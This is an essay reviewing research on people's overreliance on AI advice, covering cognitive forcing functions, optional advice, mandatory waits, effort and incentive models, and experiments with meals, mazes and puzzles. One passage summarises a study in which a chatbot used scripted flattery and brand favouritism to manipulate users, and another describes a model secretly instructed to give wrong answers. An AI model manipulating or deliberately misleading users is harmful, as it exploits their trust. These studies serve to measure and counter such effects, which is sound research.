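Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, also used meals. Participants saw pictures of two meals and chose the one that would better keep the blood sugar of a person with type 2 diabetes stable. The paper describes this as high-stakes decision making, which it would be for a patient, but the 108 participants were members of the public without medical expertise in diabetes, and they could gain at most a $1 bonus for performing well.

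Participants answered each of 20 questions unaided. They then saw the AI's choice and could change their answer, and finally saw one of six additional features and could change it again. Because everyone answered before seeing the AI's choice, the experiment cannot show whether doing so helps. It does record in detail how people respond to AI advice after committing to an answer.

| | Times the AI contradicted the first answer | Times the participant switched to the AI's answer |
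|---|---|---|
| The AI was wrong | 203 | 94 (46%) |
| The AI was right | 481 | 200 (42%) |

Participants switched answers at almost the same rate whether the AI was right or wrong. At this stage they had seen only its choice, not an explanation, and they seem to have had almost no idea which disagreements to take seriously. When the AI contradicted them, they gave up nearly half of their correct answers and kept more than half of their wrong ones. Answering first may have made them less suggestible, but it did not prevent overreliance or underreliance.

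The results also show a limitation of answering first, which can make people curious about the AI's reasons only when the AI disagrees with them. In the 2025 study, 58% of participants' first answers were wrong on the questions that the AI got wrong, compared with 29% on the other questions. Because there were only two meals to choose from, participants who answered these questions wrong had picked the same meal as the AI. Most of the AI's mistakes therefore agreed with the participant's first answer and gave them no reason to reconsider it. In the 2021 experiment, by contrast, the researchers had designed mistakes that people could see for themselves.

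Chen and colleagues classify four of their six features as cognitive forcing functions, but two of these, a display of confidence levels and a graph of past performance, only add information. Buçinca and colleagues had treated a similar confidence display as an ordinary explanation. The other two of the four prompt the user to reason. One had participants enter how confident they were in their own answer and how confident they thought the AI was. The other showed questions from the AI about how the meals would affect blood sugar.

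Neither feature significantly improved accuracy. Both appeared only after participants had given two answers, which may have been too late. One participant who had to enter confidence levels commented, "I had already made my mind up by the third phase."

The confidence display improved accuracy, but the improvement may not carry over to real use. The display showed the AI's confidence and an estimate of how likely the participant was to be right. A language model produced this estimate from the participant's earlier choices, but the researchers' prompt also included the correct answer to the current question. Participants could therefore have taken a low estimate as a hint that their choice was wrong, which no real tool could provide.

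Only 18 people used each feature, enough to detect large effects but not moderate ones. The paper is also inconsistent about the AI's questions. According to one passage, the questions made participants better at following correct suggestions and rejecting wrong ones, but according to another, they made participants worse at this. A significant fall in trust is attributed to the questions in the text but to the performance graph in the accompanying table. The study is therefore weak evidence for or against the questions.

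### Failures in psychiatry and in conversation

*Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* (2023), a study of decision support in depression care, noted that nobody had explored how cognitive forcing would affect psychiatric decisions. Vejandla, Ray and colleagues have since done so in a 2026 paper on biased AI advice about mental health emergencies. According to *AI Watchdog*, they tested three forcing functions with 373 participants who had to judge the risk of violence. None reduced the bias that the AI's recommendations introduced, and the failure was clearest among participants with a low need for cognition.

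Forcing may have failed here after helping with the meals because the type of error was different. People could see on the plate that the rice was missing, but a biased recommendation can look reasonable in every individual case, because the bias may become apparent only when someone compares many cases. A person could therefore think carefully about one patient and find nothing wrong with the advice.

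An earlier experiment on a similar decision supports a different remedy, which is to change the form of the advice so that people don't need to detect its bias. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts chose between medical and police help for people in a mental health crisis. Their decisions were unbiased without AI. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the system only flagged information about the case, without recommending an action, their decisions remained unbiased.

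Forcing also added no clear benefit in *AI Watchdog*'s own experiment on chatbot manipulation. The 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used scripted tactics such as flattery and favouring a particular brand. Without protection, they followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. A separate program that warned them at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%. When they also had to type a response to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either of the other rates. A version that explained the tactics beforehand and then required responses did not significantly reduce compliance either.

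With about 30 people in each group, the experiment was too small to establish that typing a response made the warning less effective. It also counted only manipulative recommendations, so it is unclear whether the successful warning also made people reject good advice. That warning asked people to reflect but let them continue without replying. If a prompt to reason is enough to make a design a forcing function, the successful warning was a mild forcing function, and also requiring a written answer did not help.

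## Why people accept wrong advice: intuitive thinking or saved effort

Forcing functions helped people notice that rice was missing from an ingredient list, but they did not help people who received biased advice about the risk of violence. To predict where a forcing function will work, a designer needs some idea of why people accept wrong advice.

Researchers have two main explanations for why people accept wrong advice. One is that people slip into intuitive thinking and stop examining the advice, in which case the interface should interrupt them. The other is that people judge, not always consciously, that examining the advice isn't worth the effort. In that case, making the advice easier to check or increasing the reward for being right should be enough to get people to examine it, without any interruption.

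### Intuitive thinking

Dual-process theory divides thinking into a fast, intuitive kind (System 1) and a slow, analytical kind (System 2). The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized the distinction in his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Applied to AI advice, the theory is roughly that the user sees a few sensible suggestions and forms a general impression that the system is competent. From then on, she responds to that impression and no longer examines each suggestion. Explanations do little to stop this because she takes them in just as quickly. In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, published in Communications of the ACM, the psychologist Giuseppe Riva argues that explanations often create "an illusion of understanding" instead of prompting critical thought.

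If people accept wrong advice because they are thinking intuitively, a well-timed interruption should get them to think analytically again. An interruption gives the user no new information, so she must already have been capable of finding the error. The 2021 meal experiment fits this explanation well, because about half of the unaided participants found the ingredient that the AI had missed.

Psychologists disagree about whether thinking comes in two kinds. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) summarises Keren and Schul's argument that speed, effort and conscious awareness do not reliably go together. Thinking can be fast yet deliberate, or slow yet automatic, so slowing someone down does not necessarily make her think analytically.

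People who think carefully about wrong advice may still accept it. *Thinking Twice* (2026), a paper on nudges for users of generative AI, points out that people who notice a conflict and think harder may consider alternatives, but may also just look for reasons to keep their first answer. For example, a radiologist who pauses over a wrongly suggested category could spend the pause finding features in the image that support it. She would then still be wrong, and perhaps more confident.

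### Saved effort

There is good evidence that people tend to avoid mental effort. According to Communications of the ACM, Louise David and colleagues at Radboud University analysed more than 100 studies that used a method developed by NASA, and found this tendency across a wide range of tasks and participants. But the finding fits both explanations, because analysis also takes effort in dual-process theory. The explanations differ on whether people avoid effort by default or adjust their effort according to what it would gain them.

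Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people adjust how much they rely on AI to the situation. They point out that people rarely accept an automatically suggested reply when writing an important email to their boss. In their framework, a person can rely on the AI or engage with the task, either by verifying the AI's answer or by solving the problem alone. She weighs what each strategy requires, such as time and mental effort, against its benefits, such as money or professional accomplishment. She then chooses the strategy with the highest subjective utility, meaning the one she values most on balance.

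Vasconcelos and colleagues describe this in words. A simple way to write it is:

value of a strategy = chance of a right answer × reward − effort

Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and the user alone is right 85% of the time. Checking the AI's answer catches three quarters of its mistakes, which raises accuracy to 95%. A right answer is worth 10 points, and effort is measured in the same points.

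| Strategy | Chance of a right answer | Effort | Value | Value if checking takes 1 point of effort | Value if the reward is 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 80% | 0 | **8.0** | 8.0 | 16.0 |
| Check | 95% | 2 | 7.5 | **8.5** | **17.0** |
| Solve alone | 85% | 4 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 13.0 |

At first, accepting the advice has the highest value, even though it is the least accurate strategy. Checking raises the chance of a right answer by 15 percentage points, which is worth 1.5 points but takes 2 points of effort. Checking becomes the best choice, without any interruption, if the effort falls below 1.5 points or the reward for a right answer rises above about 13.3 points.

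The user's beliefs about the AI's accuracy also affect whether she checks its advice. If she thinks the AI is right 96% of the time, she will expect checking to raise her accuracy only to 99%. That gain is worth 0.3 points, so she will accept the advice even when checking takes just 1 point of effort. A user who overestimates the AI's overall accuracy can therefore rely on it too much, even if she correctly weighs the effort of checking against the expected gain.

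Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, give a formal version of the choice between accepting and solving alone, without the option of checking. P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI and the human are right, γ is the reward for a right answer, β is the penalty for a wrong one and λ is the effort of solving. A person who maximises her expected payoff accepts the advice when

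P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

With the numbers in the example and no penalty, the last term is 4/10. Solving alone would be worth the effort only if the user were more than 40 percentage points more accurate than the AI, which is impossible when the AI is right 80% of the time. So people can accept advice that is worse than their own judgment without being biased or misinformed about the AI.

### Five experiments with mazes

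Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their framework in five online studies with 731 participants in total. Participants worked out which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI. The AI's accuracy was usually set at 80%, close to the 83.5% that people had achieved in pilot studies. The researchers used mazes because they could make the task harder without changing anything else.

The first study had 340 participants. Half saw only the exit the AI chose, and the other half also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could see the mistake.

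Without the highlighted path, people overrelied on the AI's advice more in mazes of 25 by 25 squares than in 10 by 10 mazes, as the framework predicts. The path made no noticeable difference to overreliance at either size, but it reduced overreliance in 50 by 50 mazes, which were very laborious to solve. It also increased overall accuracy on these mazes, so people were not just rejecting more advice. The forcing functions in the 2021 meal experiment had not increased overall accuracy.

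The researchers had expected the path to reduce overreliance in the medium mazes too. They suggest that these mazes were not hard enough for the path to save much effort. This is plausible, but unless someone measures the effort beforehand, the framework is flexible enough that researchers can attribute almost any failed prediction to too small a saving.

In the second study, another 170 participants saw the AI's path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right". The list contained the same information as the highlighted path but was more tedious to check. On both medium and hard mazes, people who saw the list overrelied more than people in the first study who had seen the highlighted path. They did no better than people who had received no explanation.

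A small exploratory study then made the AI's mistakes as obvious as possible on hard mazes. For 16 participants, the highlighted path stopped where it hit a wall, and for 15 others, it turned blue from that point on. The blue-path group showed no overreliance. With so few people, this mainly shows that people don't follow advice they can plainly see is wrong. A real system that could detect its own mistakes this reliably also would not need a human to catch them.

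In the fourth study, each of 114 participants solved some hard mazes for one cent per correct answer and others for 50 cents. They overrelied less when the reward was higher. The highlighted path again reduced overreliance.

The last study, with 76 participants, measured how much people valued the explanations. They could solve a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits, or with the suggestion and an explanation for a smaller amount that started at 50. The smaller amount fell whenever they chose the explanation and rose whenever they refused it. The number of credits they were willing to give up after five rounds measured the explanation's value to them. Participants valued highlighted paths about 17 credits more on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 credits more than written directions.

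This confirms that people value explanations that save them effort, but it does not show that saving effort makes them catch more mistakes. On medium mazes, people were now willing to give up more credits for the highlighted path, even though it had not reduced overreliance on those mazes in the first study.

The maze results are good evidence that explanations can work when they make errors easy to see. But in few real tasks are errors as easy to see as a path that goes through a wall. If a mammography tool highlights the region that influenced its suggestion, the radiologist still has to judge whether the region looks suspicious, which is the hard part. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations were unusually perfect. They also mention a study in which clinicians had no time for explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that the tool had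 been clinically validated. The clinicians wanted a sound basis for a general impression of the tool so that they would not have to examine every case.

### Forcing functions as changes to cost

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that a forcing function works by making reliance on the AI take more effort. In this framework, it does not need to switch anyone from intuition to analysis. Elsewhere in the paper, they suggest that the forcing functions in the 2021 experiment worked by making the task more difficult. That is a different claim, and it fits poorly with their own finding that people overrelied on the AI more when the mazes were harder.

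The earlier example shows how making reliance take more effort could work. Suppose the user must solve the problem herself before she can see the AI's answer. She has then used 4 points of effort whatever she does next. Comparing the two answers might take only 0.5 points more, because she already knows the problem.

| After solving the problem first | Chance of a right answer | Total effort | Value |
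|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to the AI's answer without checking | 80% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Keep her own answer | 85% | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Compare the two answers | 95% | 4.5 | **5.0** |

Comparing is now the user's best choice, but it leaves her with 5 points instead of the 8 she had from accepting, so she has good reason to dislike the design. She can also avoid the effort by entering a random first answer and then accepting the AI's answer, which gives her 8 points again. On this account, a forcing function works only if evading it takes about as much effort as complying.

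A mandatory wait works slightly differently. It lasts just as long whether or not the user thinks during it, so it does not penalise acceptance in particular. But if time makes up half the burden of checking, and she can check during the wait, then checking adds only 1 point to her burden instead of 2, which is enough to make it worthwhile in the example.

A button that reveals the advice takes almost no effort to click, so the saved-effort framework gives little reason to expect it to help. Dual-process theory gives more reason to expect a benefit, because even a brief interruption might make the user think. The 2021 experiment included such a button but was too small to show whether it worked.

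Under either explanation, forcing functions are unlikely to help much when checking cannot reveal the mistake, as with the biased psychiatric advice. In the framework's terms, checking then takes effort but has no benefit.

### Tests with money and feedback

Holstein and colleagues tested whether people would rely less on AI if solving problems alone paid better. They asked 180 online participants to identify objects in up to 30 distorted images within five minutes. For each image, participants saw the AI's answer and confidence level, then either accepted the answer or solved the problem themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus a 3-pence bonus whenever they solved an image correctly themselves. A third also earned 3 pence, but the bonus was 6 pence and applied only to images where the AI was less confident.

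The first group accepted the AI's answer without trying to solve the problem 51% of the time. This fell to 13% with the constant bonus and 20% with the targeted one. People responded to the payments, but not always by thinking harder. With the constant bonus, participants chose to solve the problem and then gave the same answer as the AI 45% of the time, compared with 17% in the first group. Some of this must have been genuine agreement, but participants also admitted to choosing this option just for the bonus.

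Accuracy hardly changed, at 64.3% without a bonus, 63.2% with the constant bonus and 65.3% with the targeted one. On the images that people usually identified better than the AI, accuracy rose from 50% without a bonus to 57% with the targeted bonus. The paper reports these differences as statistically significant, but they are small for groups of 60 people, and the significance seems to depend heavily on how the researchers weighted the participants. The drop in acceptance is much more convincing than the gains in accuracy.

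The bonuses also made people accept the AI's answer less often where the AI usually did better than humans. Acceptance fell from 73% to 30% with the constant bonus and to 52% with the targeted one. Any design that penalises acceptance or rewards independence carries this risk, since the user faces the same incentive whether the advice is right or wrong.

Feedback may help people tell correct advice from faulty advice. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), participants got better at this when they were paid for accuracy and given immediate feedback. They rejected faulty advice more often and followed correct advice slightly more often. Because the study combined the two, it is unclear whether the money or the feedback was responsible. The money gave participants a reason to check, and the feedback also showed them how often the AI was wrong.

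*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested financial incentives without feedback. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could decline to answer any question. The researchers chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong and did not tell participants this.

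In the fourth of the five experiments, participants without AI declined to answer 32% of the time and answered correctly 28% of the time. With AI available, they declined 2% of the time and were right 11% of the time. The researchers then offered other participants 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. Those with access to AI requested its advice for an average of 4.5 questions instead of 5.3, declined to answer 8% of the time, and were right 16% of the time.

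The money helped, as the effort explanation predicts, but it closed only a small part of the gap. The stakes were low, although the possible bonus was large compared with the base payment of 30 pence. The researchers also didn't record whether people looked up answers, so part of the improvement may have come from web searches.

People in this experiment could decline to answer. Saying "I don't know" takes no more effort than copying the AI's answer, so a wish to save effort cannot explain why people chose to copy. With money at stake, copying made sense only if they thought the AI was more likely to be right than wrong. Confidence ratings from another of the experiments suggest that they did. Without money at stake, average confidence was 30 out of 100 for people without AI and 76 for people with it. People seem to have greatly overestimated the AI, which is closer to the general impression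 in the dual-process account than to a reluctance to check.

Other people's behaviour may also affect whether users accept wrong advice. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) describes a simulation in which users copy what they see others do. Making checking easier did not improve their decisions on its own, but letting users see others check did. The result depends on the simulation's assumptions, so it is a hypothesis to test with real people.

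### What would separate the explanations

Intuitive thinking and saved effort can each account for much of the evidence, including why people accept wrong advice, why ordinary AI explanations often fail to prevent this, and why answering before seeing the advice might help. Even the effect of money doesn't distinguish between them, because a reward could motivate someone to switch from intuition to analysis.

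| Observation | If people think intuitively | If people save effort |
|---|---|---|
| An interruption that costs almost no effort reduces overreliance | Expected | Hard to explain |
| Easier checking reduces overreliance without an interruption | Surprising, unless the error catches the eye | Expected |
| People follow wrong advice when declining is just as easy | Expected | Requires a mistaken belief about the AI |

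The maze studies provide the second observation, although people may notice a path that turns blue at a wall without analyzing anything. The film experiments provide the third. Evidence for the first is weaker. A warning that required no reply helped people resist a manipulative chatbot, but it also alerted them that something was wrong, so it did more than interrupt them.

The two explanations are also compatible. People may estimate the AI's accuracy from a general impression of its competence, then use that estimate to decide whether checking is worth the effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to keep such impressions constant by never telling participants how accurate the AI was and giving no feedback after the practice rounds. Their results therefore show that effort matters when beliefs about the AI are held constant, but not how much it matters compared with those beliefs.

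Researchers could test the two explanations more directly by giving one group a nearly effortless interruption, another an easier way to check the AI's advice, a third both, and a fourth neither. They would also have to record how people respond to correct advice. If the interruption worked only when checking was easy, designers would need to provide both.

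## Advice shown only on request or only in part

Hiding the AI's advice behind a button is one of the least demanding cognitive forcing functions. A radiologist, for example, opens a mammogram and sees only the image. If she wants a suggestion from the software, she clicks the button and the suggested category appears. She then has to judge the suggestion, as she would if it had been on the screen from the start.

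Hiding the AI's suggested category until the user clicks to see it can help only before the click, because the interface does nothing afterward to protect her from a wrong suggestion. She has to look at the image before she has anything to agree with, and deciding whether to ask may make her notice how unsure she is.

A radiologist who sees the software's advice only on request may ask for it by reflex as soon as each image opens, which makes the design equivalent to ordinary advice with an extra click. She may also stop asking altogether. That does the most harm when she is confident but wrong, because she sees no reason to ask. If she overlooks a faint tumour and takes the breast to be healthy, the software cannot point out the tumour unless she asks. Even if she asks only when she is unsure, she may trust the advice more because she sought it.

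### Who asks for advice

People often resist advice they did not ask for, especially when it contradicts what they already think. Psychologists call this reactance, a reaction against a threat to one's freedom to choose. Miller (2023) similarly argues in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that AI recommendations take control away from the decision-maker. A request button gives some of that control back, which may reduce underreliance because a radiologist who wanted a suggestion is probably more open to it. But she would be just as open to a wrong suggestion, so this effect alone would not improve reliance discrimination.

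*Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) studied a language model that offers help without waiting for a request. Most participants seem to have preferred this, and only three explicitly wanted more autonomy. The paper warns that users may start putting off action in the hope that help will arrive. A request button would at least make such users decide whether they need help.

Asking for AI advice and relying on it may be separate decisions. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), participants planned events and could request AI advice. Those who rated their own planning ability lower, or thought AI more helpful for the task, asked more often, but neither rating predicted how much they relied on the advice. Participants gave these ratings only at the end, so their experience with the AI may have shaped the ratings rather than the reverse. If asking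 and relying are separate, a button for requesting advice directly affects whether people ask, but it changes how much they rely on the advice only if the pause changes how they think.

Many of the participants also said afterwards that they had never considered using generative AI to plan an event. Some people may therefore never ask for advice because it doesn't occur to them that the tool could help, rather than because they have rejected the advice.

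In one experiment in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), participants working with AI recommendations could click a button to see a second opinion, which the researchers attributed to another online worker. This could help people who already doubt a recommendation, but those who accept it without question need the check most and have no reason to click.

### The cognitive surrender experiments

In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested three forcing functions, including a button for requesting the AI's advice, but their clear result was for the three designs combined. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School, provides much more evidence on optional advice, from three experiments with 1,372 participants in total.

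Participants answered seven questions from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a typical puzzle, five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, and the question is how long 100 machines would take to make 100. Many people think of 100 minutes, but the answer is five, because each machine takes five minutes to make one widget.

A chat window with GPT-4o appeared beside each question. Participants could ask it as much as they liked, or ignore it, before typing their own answer. For each question, hidden instructions told the model to give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short justification.

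The first experiment took place in a laboratory, with 238 people who had access to the AI and 121 who did not.

| | The AI's answer was right | The AI's answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants consulted the AI | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Those who consulted it followed its answer | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Correct final answers, whether or not they consulted it | 71.0% | 31.5% |

Without AI, participants answered 45.8% of the questions correctly.

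The two consultation rates are almost the same because nobody could know before asking whether the answer would be right. With any request button, a user can judge whether she needs help with a case, but not whether the help will be good. In real use, she may even ask most often where the advice is least reliable, because the cases that make a person unsure are often hard for the AI as well.

A rough calculation suggests that optional access can cut overreliance by nearly half, but that it cuts the use of correct advice by about as much. If everyone had seen the AI's answer to every question and followed it as often as those who chose to consult it, they would have followed 93% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. Because they consulted the AI only about half the time, they actually followed it on about 50% of the questions where it was right and 42% of those where it was wrong.

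The calculation assumes that people who did not ask for the advice would have treated it like those who did, which may be wrong. The experiments cannot test this assumption, because everyone with access to the AI had to ask for its answers. They show how people use optional advice, but they cannot show whether making it optional improves people's judgement or whether people trust an answer more because they asked for it. Testing the effect on trust would require giving some people the same answers unasked.

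Shaw and Nave observed what they call cognitive surrender, in which a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people use a tool as part of their own reasoning. Across the three experiments, participants who consulted the AI when it was wrong adopted its answer 73.2% of the time. In 19.7% of cases they rejected it and answered correctly, and in the other 7.1% they rejected it but still got the question wrong.

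The researchers counted every adopted wrong answer as surrender, which the data don't fully support. The AI gave the wrong answer that people are tempted to give on their own, so some participants may have reached it alone and then asked the AI to confirm it. Because more than half of the unaided answers were also wrong, the drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm than the 80% who followed wrong advice.

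Access to the AI also made people more confident (77% on average, versus 65% without it), although about half of its answers were wrong. People who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. This is a problem for designs in which users are meant to ask for advice only when they are unsure, because they need some sense of when the advice was wrong.

### People who rarely ask and people in a hurry

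In the second experiment, 485 participants had access to the AI on all but one question, and some had only 30 seconds per question. Of these participants, 170 consulted the AI at most once.

| | No time limit | 30 seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely consulted the AI | 51.5% correct | 34.0% correct |
| Consulted it at least twice, AI right | 80.0% correct | 71.3% correct |
| Consulted it at least twice, AI wrong | 20.4% correct | 12.1% correct |

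Without a time limit, people who rarely asked for advice did about as well as frequent users, who averaged roughly 50% across right and wrong advice, but only because the AI was wrong half the time. If it had been right on 90% of the questions and the frequent users had treated its advice the same way, they would have answered about 74% correctly. People who rarely ask miss more correct answers as the tool gets more accurate, so a hospital that buys an accurate tool should track who has stopped asking for its advice.

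The accuracy of people who rarely asked for the AI's advice did not differ significantly from that of people who solved the puzzles without AI. They trusted AI less than frequent users did and scored a little higher on need for cognition, but they did no better on a test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. They seem to have avoided the AI because of their attitudes, not because they needed it less.

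People with a time limit consulted the AI no more often than people without one (on 49.9% of the questions, compared with 53.9%). When they did consult it, they followed 67.4% of its right answers and 72.3% of its wrong ones, so they showed no sign of being able to distinguish the two. People without a time limit were only slightly more selective, following 80.3% of right answers and 74.6% of wrong ones, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

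### Incentives and feedback

The third experiment tested whether people would use the same optional AI more carefully if they had a reason to. Of 450 online participants, 238 earned 20 cents for each correct answer, plus an entry in a $20 lottery, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The others received neither the bonus nor the feedback. Everyone answered one of the seven questions without AI, at a random point in the sequence.

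| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice after asking | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed wrong advice after asking | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Correct on the question without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |

The gap between how often people followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice grew from about 8 to about 35 percentage points. The request button did not cause any of this improvement, since both groups had it.

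Much of the improvement probably came from people solving the puzzles better, because their accuracy without AI rose by 22 percentage points, more than with AI of either kind. Someone who works out that the answer is five minutes will easily reject 100. But wrong advice still lowered accuracy among participants with the bonus and feedback, from 64.2% on the question without AI to 45.5% when the AI was wrong.

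This group answered 63.3% of all the questions with AI access correctly, about the same as without it. The group with no bonus or feedback did better with AI access, at 49.6% compared with 42.4%. An AI that is right half the time can therefore help people who are not trying very hard, but stop being useful to them if they try harder. The figures without AI are less certain because each person contributed only one answer to them.

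Few workplaces could provide this feedback. A radiologist may wait months to learn whether a suspicious area was cancer, and she will never find out whether she was right about many of the patients she clears.

### Explanations with parts missing

A designer can also show the advice immediately but withhold part of the explanation. The user then has to work out the missing part and may notice if it does not fit the advice.

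de Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, tested this in two experiments. In the first, 264 participants looked for the shortest path through a weighted graph, a network in which each link has a length. In the second, 210 participants corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone saw a suggested solution, with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one. *AI Watchdog* describes the middle condition as a partial solution, but only the explanation was incomplete.

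In an invented example of how the three versions might differ, the AI suggests travelling from A to D through B, along links of length 4 and 7. The route through C has two links of length 5.

- With no explanation, the user sees only the suggested route and has to find and add up the alternatives herself.
- A partial explanation might give the total for the suggested route, 11, and leave her to work out the other.
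- A full explanation would give both totals, 11 and 10, and the mistake would be obvious.

Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* reports that partial explanations have reduced overreliance, but does not mention how they compare with full ones. That comparison matters more to a designer, who could show the full explanation instead.

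Overreliance fell as the amount of explanation rose, which fits poorly with the idea that more forcing is better. If people catch mistakes because the interface makes them think, those who had to fill in the gaps in a partial explanation should have done best. The partial explanation did reduce overreliance compared with no explanation, but the extra information it gave could account for that entire benefit. The result would show that the gaps helped only if people had done better with the partial explanation than with the full one.

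The effort explanation accounts for this more easily. When people must answer first, they have to do some work before they can accept the AI's suggestion. A partial explanation makes the suggestion harder to check but no harder to accept, because the suggested answer is already on the screen. Unless people are curious enough to work out the missing part, the added effort discourages checking rather than acceptance.

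A person could check the answers in both tasks, though, and in such tasks an explanation can reduce overreliance if it makes checking easy, as the highlighted paths did in the hardest mazes. Leaving a gap in the explanation might still help when the full version is convincing but doesn't reveal the mistake, a situation these two experiments do not cover. For example, a full list of image features supporting the wrong BI-RADS category could sound convincing, and a radiologist might look harder if she had to find one of the features herself.

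The results do show that the user's ability matters. Sander de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, adds that participants engaged with the cognitive forcing when they felt able to reason alone, and otherwise relied on the AI. A gap in the advice is useful only to users who think they can fill it. If the problem is too hard for a user, the gap removes help and leaves only the AI's answer.

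It is difficult to decide who should get partial advice. De Jong suggests that withholding may help novices develop their own reasoning, whereas experts who can already evaluate advice may find it tedious. But novices are also the most likely to feel they need the missing part. A designer would have to leave gaps small enough for novices to fill, which requires knowing fairly well what each user can do.

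### Miller's objection

Miller objects that in all these designs the AI still gives its own opinion. He asks readers to imagine two friends. Bluster always says what he thinks is the right decision and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it. Miller compares most AI tools to Bluster and writes that with cognitive forcing, "Bluster pauses before stating their opinion."

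Miller objects that the user's attention still goes to one recommendation, chosen by the machine, and that the user gets no help with the other options. A radiologist who clicks the button and doubts the suggested category learns nothing about the category she had in mind. Miller describes cognitive forcing as showing the explanation before the recommendation, whereas the request button in 2021 hid both until the user clicked, but his objections apply to both designs.

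Miller's alternative, which he calls evaluative AI, makes no single recommendation. His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions from an image and some details about the patient. The tool highlights three of seven possible diagnoses as reasonably likely. The doctor picks one to examine, say basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The tool lists the evidence for it (the lesion is on the back, has a typical colour and scarring, and sometimes bleeds) and against it (the lesion is asymmetric, itches and has recently changed colour). The doctor can then examine the other two diagnoses in the same way.

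The evidence against a diagnosis is the important addition. Miller cites Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions quickly settled on a diagnosis and then looked for evidence that it was wrong. Miller therefore also resists the idea that tools should suppress intuition, since an expert's first guess is often good and she needs help testing it.

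The proposal does not remove the risk of overreliance. Highlighting three diagnoses out of seven is already advice, and if the correct one is among the other four, the doctor may never consider it. The machine also supplies the evidence, so if it misreads the image, the evidence it lists for every diagnosis can be misleading. Miller acknowledges that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that his approach is unlikely to reduce mental effort. He recommends it for important, infrequent decisions, which would exclude a radiologist reading many routine screening images.

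Miller reports that only three of more than 100 people at a talk preferred Bluster. That is weak evidence about what people would use at work, where Prudence would take more time than Bluster.

*AI Help Me Think but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later tested a similar idea by having participants make investment decisions with two kinds of AI. One recommended what to do, and the other responded to the participant's own reasoning. The AI that responded to participants' reasoning fitted better into their thinking and led to slightly better outcomes, but the one that made recommendations took less mental effort and gave them more new ideas. A tool that starts from the user's reasoning may be good at finding flaws in it, but it is less likely to raise a possibility the user has missed.

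## Mandatory waits and slowed responses

A mandatory wait controls when the user sees the advice, whereas a request button leaves that choice to her. How much the wait helps depends on what she does during it.

Designers can put the delay in three places.

| Delay | How a radiologist could use it | How she could waste it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the advice appears | Form her own reading of the mammogram and compare the suggestion with it | Check her messages and return when the suggestion is on the screen |
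| Between the advice and the permitted response | Look at the image again to test the suggested category | Look only for features that support the category, or do nothing |
| While the advice streams onto the screen | Compare each sentence with the image as it arrives | Read along and never go back to the image |

Only a delay before the AI's advice gives decision makers time to form an opinion that the AI has not influenced. If the delay comes later, they already have the advice to anchor on, so they have to use the time to question it.

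Long waits also make users more likely to turn to something else. Attention starts to drift after about ten seconds, according to usability guidance summarised in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026). The wait in the 2021 meal experiment was 30 seconds, three times as long.

### A slow algorithm

In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) questioned whether software should always respond as quickly as possible. Speed suits a word processor, but they suggested that a slower response might be worthwhile when an algorithm helps someone decide whether to consider a prisoner for parole.

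Park's (2020) master's thesis, *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, describes a series of online and in-person studies in which people did visual recognition tasks with an algorithm's advice. When the algorithm responded more slowly, participants followed good algorithms more and bad algorithms somewhat less. In interviews, participants in the in-person study said they used the wait to think about the task and to compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's.

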